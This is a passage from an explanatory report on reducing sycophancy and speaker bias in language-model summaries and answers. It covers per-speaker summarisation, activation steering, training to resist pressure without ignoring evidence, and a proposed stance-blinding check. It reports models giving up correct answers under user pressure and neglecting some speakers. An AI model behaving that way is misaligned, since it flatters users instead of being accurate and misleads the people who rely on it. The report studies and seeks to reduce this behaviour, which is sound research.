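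One of their measures compares the share of summary sentences on each side with that side's share of the sources, and lower scores are fairer. They added the counting step to a prompt that already asked for step-by-step thinking. For reviews, the scores of the three GPT models fell by 0.2 to 4.3 points, while those of the two Llama models rose by 1.0 and 4.4. For tweets, three models improved by 0.8 to 5.3 points and two got slightly worse. (The key to the published results labels decreases as regressions, but this appears to be a mistake, since lower scores are better and the discussion treats them as gains.)

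Llama 3.1 8B did worse on both tasks, possibly because it didn't follow the instruction to count. In one output, it went straight to the summary, while the 70B version counted first. When Huang and colleagues supplied the correct counts in the prompt, the summaries were the fairest of all. Counting the opinions in a separate step and giving the model the result therefore seems better than asking it to count and write in one reply.

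Proportional summaries work well for questions such as what customers thought of a product, and less well for deciding how much space to give an argument. If 27 of 30 speakers at a public meeting support a congestion charge, a summary should report that, but the three opponents may have raised the most serious point. A summary of the arguments should include that point without weakening it and state separately how many people made it.

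### Summarising each speaker first

Models also tend to neglect speakers in the middle of long debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, studied this in 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. They had five models summarise each debate: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 4B. A separate model then used only the summary to reconstruct what each speaker had said, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech.

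Measuring similarity speaker by speaker catches swapped opinions that an overall similarity score misses. In a toy debate about spending money on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opinions scored 0.72 on overall similarity, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. When similarity was measured by speaker, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase scored 0.56.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias towards early or late speakers. Two other methods broke the task into steps. In the shorter one, the model summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, then combined these notes. In the longer one, it also merged the notes under each heading into a separate summary before writing the final text.

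Only the longer method worked consistently. The shorter one made Phi-4 and Gemma neglect middle speakers even more. The regression results imply the following scores for how faithfully Claude Sonnet 4 represented a speaker.

| Speaker's place in the debate | One-step summary | Longer method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Last | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The middle speaker gained, but the first speaker lost. The longer method also needs about 30 model calls instead of one for a debate with 25 speeches.

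Speakers from left-of-centre parties still fared better, mainly because the summaries left out more of what other speakers said. Speakers of languages other than English also remained at a disadvantage. Giving each speaker separate notes therefore helps prevent omissions caused by speaking order, but a model can still favour some notes when it combines them. Cunningham and colleagues did not vary the reader's stance. The method could still be useful for a reader with a known view, because the model could write the notes before receiving any information about the reader.

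### Steering the model's activations

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can also try to detect sycophancy with a classifier and reduce it by steering the activations while the model writes. Baez and colleagues' classifier was less reliable for opinions than for facts. Shapira and colleagues found that classifiers and steering directions carried over to new questions and wordings less reliably than setting selected weights to zero.

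Steering can affect behaviour that developers want to keep. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* compares two directions in four small open models. The first represents how activations change when a user challenges the model without evidence, and the second represents how they change when the model receives evidence. The two directions were similar in every model and on every dataset, with average cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84. Steering away from the first could therefore also weaken the model's response to evidence.

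The researchers tried to separate the two by removing the part of each direction that it shared with the other:

*adjusted pressure direction = v_p − [(v_p · v_e) ÷ (v_e · v_e)] × v_e*

Here *v_p* is the pressure direction and *v_e* is the evidence direction. The tests covered 36 combinations of model, component and steering target, using questions about common misconceptions. A combination counted as successful if the model did not yield more to pressure and corrected more of its mistakes after seeing evidence. The adjustment raised the number of successes from five to ten.

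Steering worked best on Gemma 3 4B, which gave up correct answers 10.3 points less often and corrected its mistakes 6 to 10 points more often. But this result came from steering without the adjustment, and the researchers chose it after trying many settings, so it probably overstates what a developer could expect on new questions. A test of steering should also include plain facts, because Buchan's intervention also reduced agreement with some true statements.

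### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Remedies for sycophancy can make a model ignore good evidence, such as the opponent's count of the cars in his street. The same study of four small models tested this on factual and numerical questions. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure; otherwise, the model received a note containing evidence for the right answer.

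Before any training, the models gave up 17% to 74% of their correct answers under pressure, and corrected 54% to 64% of their mistakes after reading the note. They corrected only 40% to 56% when the same note was presented as the user's own idea. Models can thus accept a user's opinion too readily and still be too reluctant to accept evidence when it comes from the user.

The researchers then trained the models on pairs of replies to prefer keeping a correct answer over giving it up. The effects on Llama 3.1 8B differed greatly between datasets. The figures are changes in percentage points.

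| Questions | Gives up correct answers | Corrects mistakes after a reference note | Corrects mistakes after a user's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Facts about lesser-known subjects | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Checking factual claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Mathematical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |

On claim-checking and mathematics, the model resisted pressure largely because it became less likely to change its answer for any reason. On lesser-known facts, it got better at both resisting pressure and using evidence, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Across the four models and four datasets, the training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. Updating also fell in nine of those 12, though some losses were small, such as the 3 points on common misconceptions. In the other four cases, all involving Qwen3 8B, the training increased yielding,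 which had been rare in that model beforehand.

Training on both goals together worked better, reducing yielding without a recorded loss of updating in nine of the 16 cases. A developer who trains a model to resist pressure should therefore include examples where the model ought to change its position, and test both behaviours afterwards.

The trade-off also occurs with prompts. Shapira and colleagues gave models anti-sycophancy instructions that mentioned only the user. They also steered the activations of two open models. The more these remedies reduced adoption of the user's suggestions, the more they reduced adoption of suggestions from reliable sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in four frontier models and 0.90 in the two open models.

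Bhalla and Gligorić reached a more favourable conclusion about their five-question prompt. They asked Claude Sonnet 100 contested questions with a paragraph of supporting evidence, a paragraph of opposing evidence, or no evidence. When the user suggested the answer was yes, the model answered yes about 43% of the time without evidence, 57% to 59% with supporting evidence, and 28% to 32% with opposing evidence. SWAY scores stayed close to zero, so the model's answers followed the evidence rather than the user's suggestion.

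This shows that the prompt did not make Claude ignore evidence. The prompt may still have weakened Claude's response to evidence, because the researchers did not measure how much the same evidence would have moved Claude without it. If the rise without the prompt had been 30 points, the 15-point rise with it would mean that the prompt halved the effect of good evidence and still passed the test. The result covers one model and one remedy, and is compatible with the losses found elsewhere.

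The objection applies less to hiding the user's position, because a person can remove an opinion from a request and leave the evidence in. This prevents the opinion from influencing the answer without making the model more stubborn.

### A proposed check

The remedies suggest a procedure for replying to contested questions, but no published experiment appears to have tested all of it.

1. **Remove the user stance.** Take out the user's opinion and any wording that reveals it. Keep the question, the facts the user reports and any practical needs.
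2. **Draft without it.** Send the edited request in a new conversation, preferably several times. The opinions that recur in these drafts form the reference set.
3. **Restore only what the task needs.** If the user asked for a speech in favour of the charge, the model needs to know the side. If the user asked for help in deciding, it does not.
4. **Compare the opinions on each side.** List the atomic opinions in the final reply and check them against the reference set for omissions, weaker wording, additions and changes in space.
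5. **Explain or undo each difference.** Keep a change that follows from the user's request or circumstances, and reverse one that follows only from the user's opinion.

Suppose the opponent writes: "I'm leaning against this tax on drivers. I run a bakery in the zone and take deliveries at five in the morning. Should the city introduce it?" The edited request would replace "this tax on drivers" with "a congestion charge" and remove the statement that he is leaning against it, but keep the bakery and the delivery time. If the drafts usually contain three opinions on each side and the final reply has one for the charge and three against, the two missing opinions for the charge need explaining. Leaving out a point about commuters could be fair tailoring to a baker, but leaving out cleaner air because he opposes the charge would be suppression.

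With five drafts and one final reply, the check takes six calls to write the texts and six more to extract their opinions, before any matching. That may be reasonable for a public information service or for testing a model before release, but it is too slow for most conversations. A version with one draft would need fewer calls, but it could mistake chance differences for bias.

The check would also miss some problems. If the model leans towards the charge for everyone, the reference set will too, so a contested topic may also need a list of arguments from an outside source. Some facts reveal a stance even after editing, since a model may infer that a baker in the zone opposes the charge. Repeating the check with the user's stance reversed would expose differences caused by the stated view, but not those caused by this inference.

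A first experiment could compare three replies to the same users: an ordinary reply, the blinded draft sent unchanged, and the reply after the check. Each request would need a second version in which the user holds the opposite stance, and some requests should contain real evidence. If the blinded draft proved as useful as the checked reply and no more biased, the later steps could be dropped.
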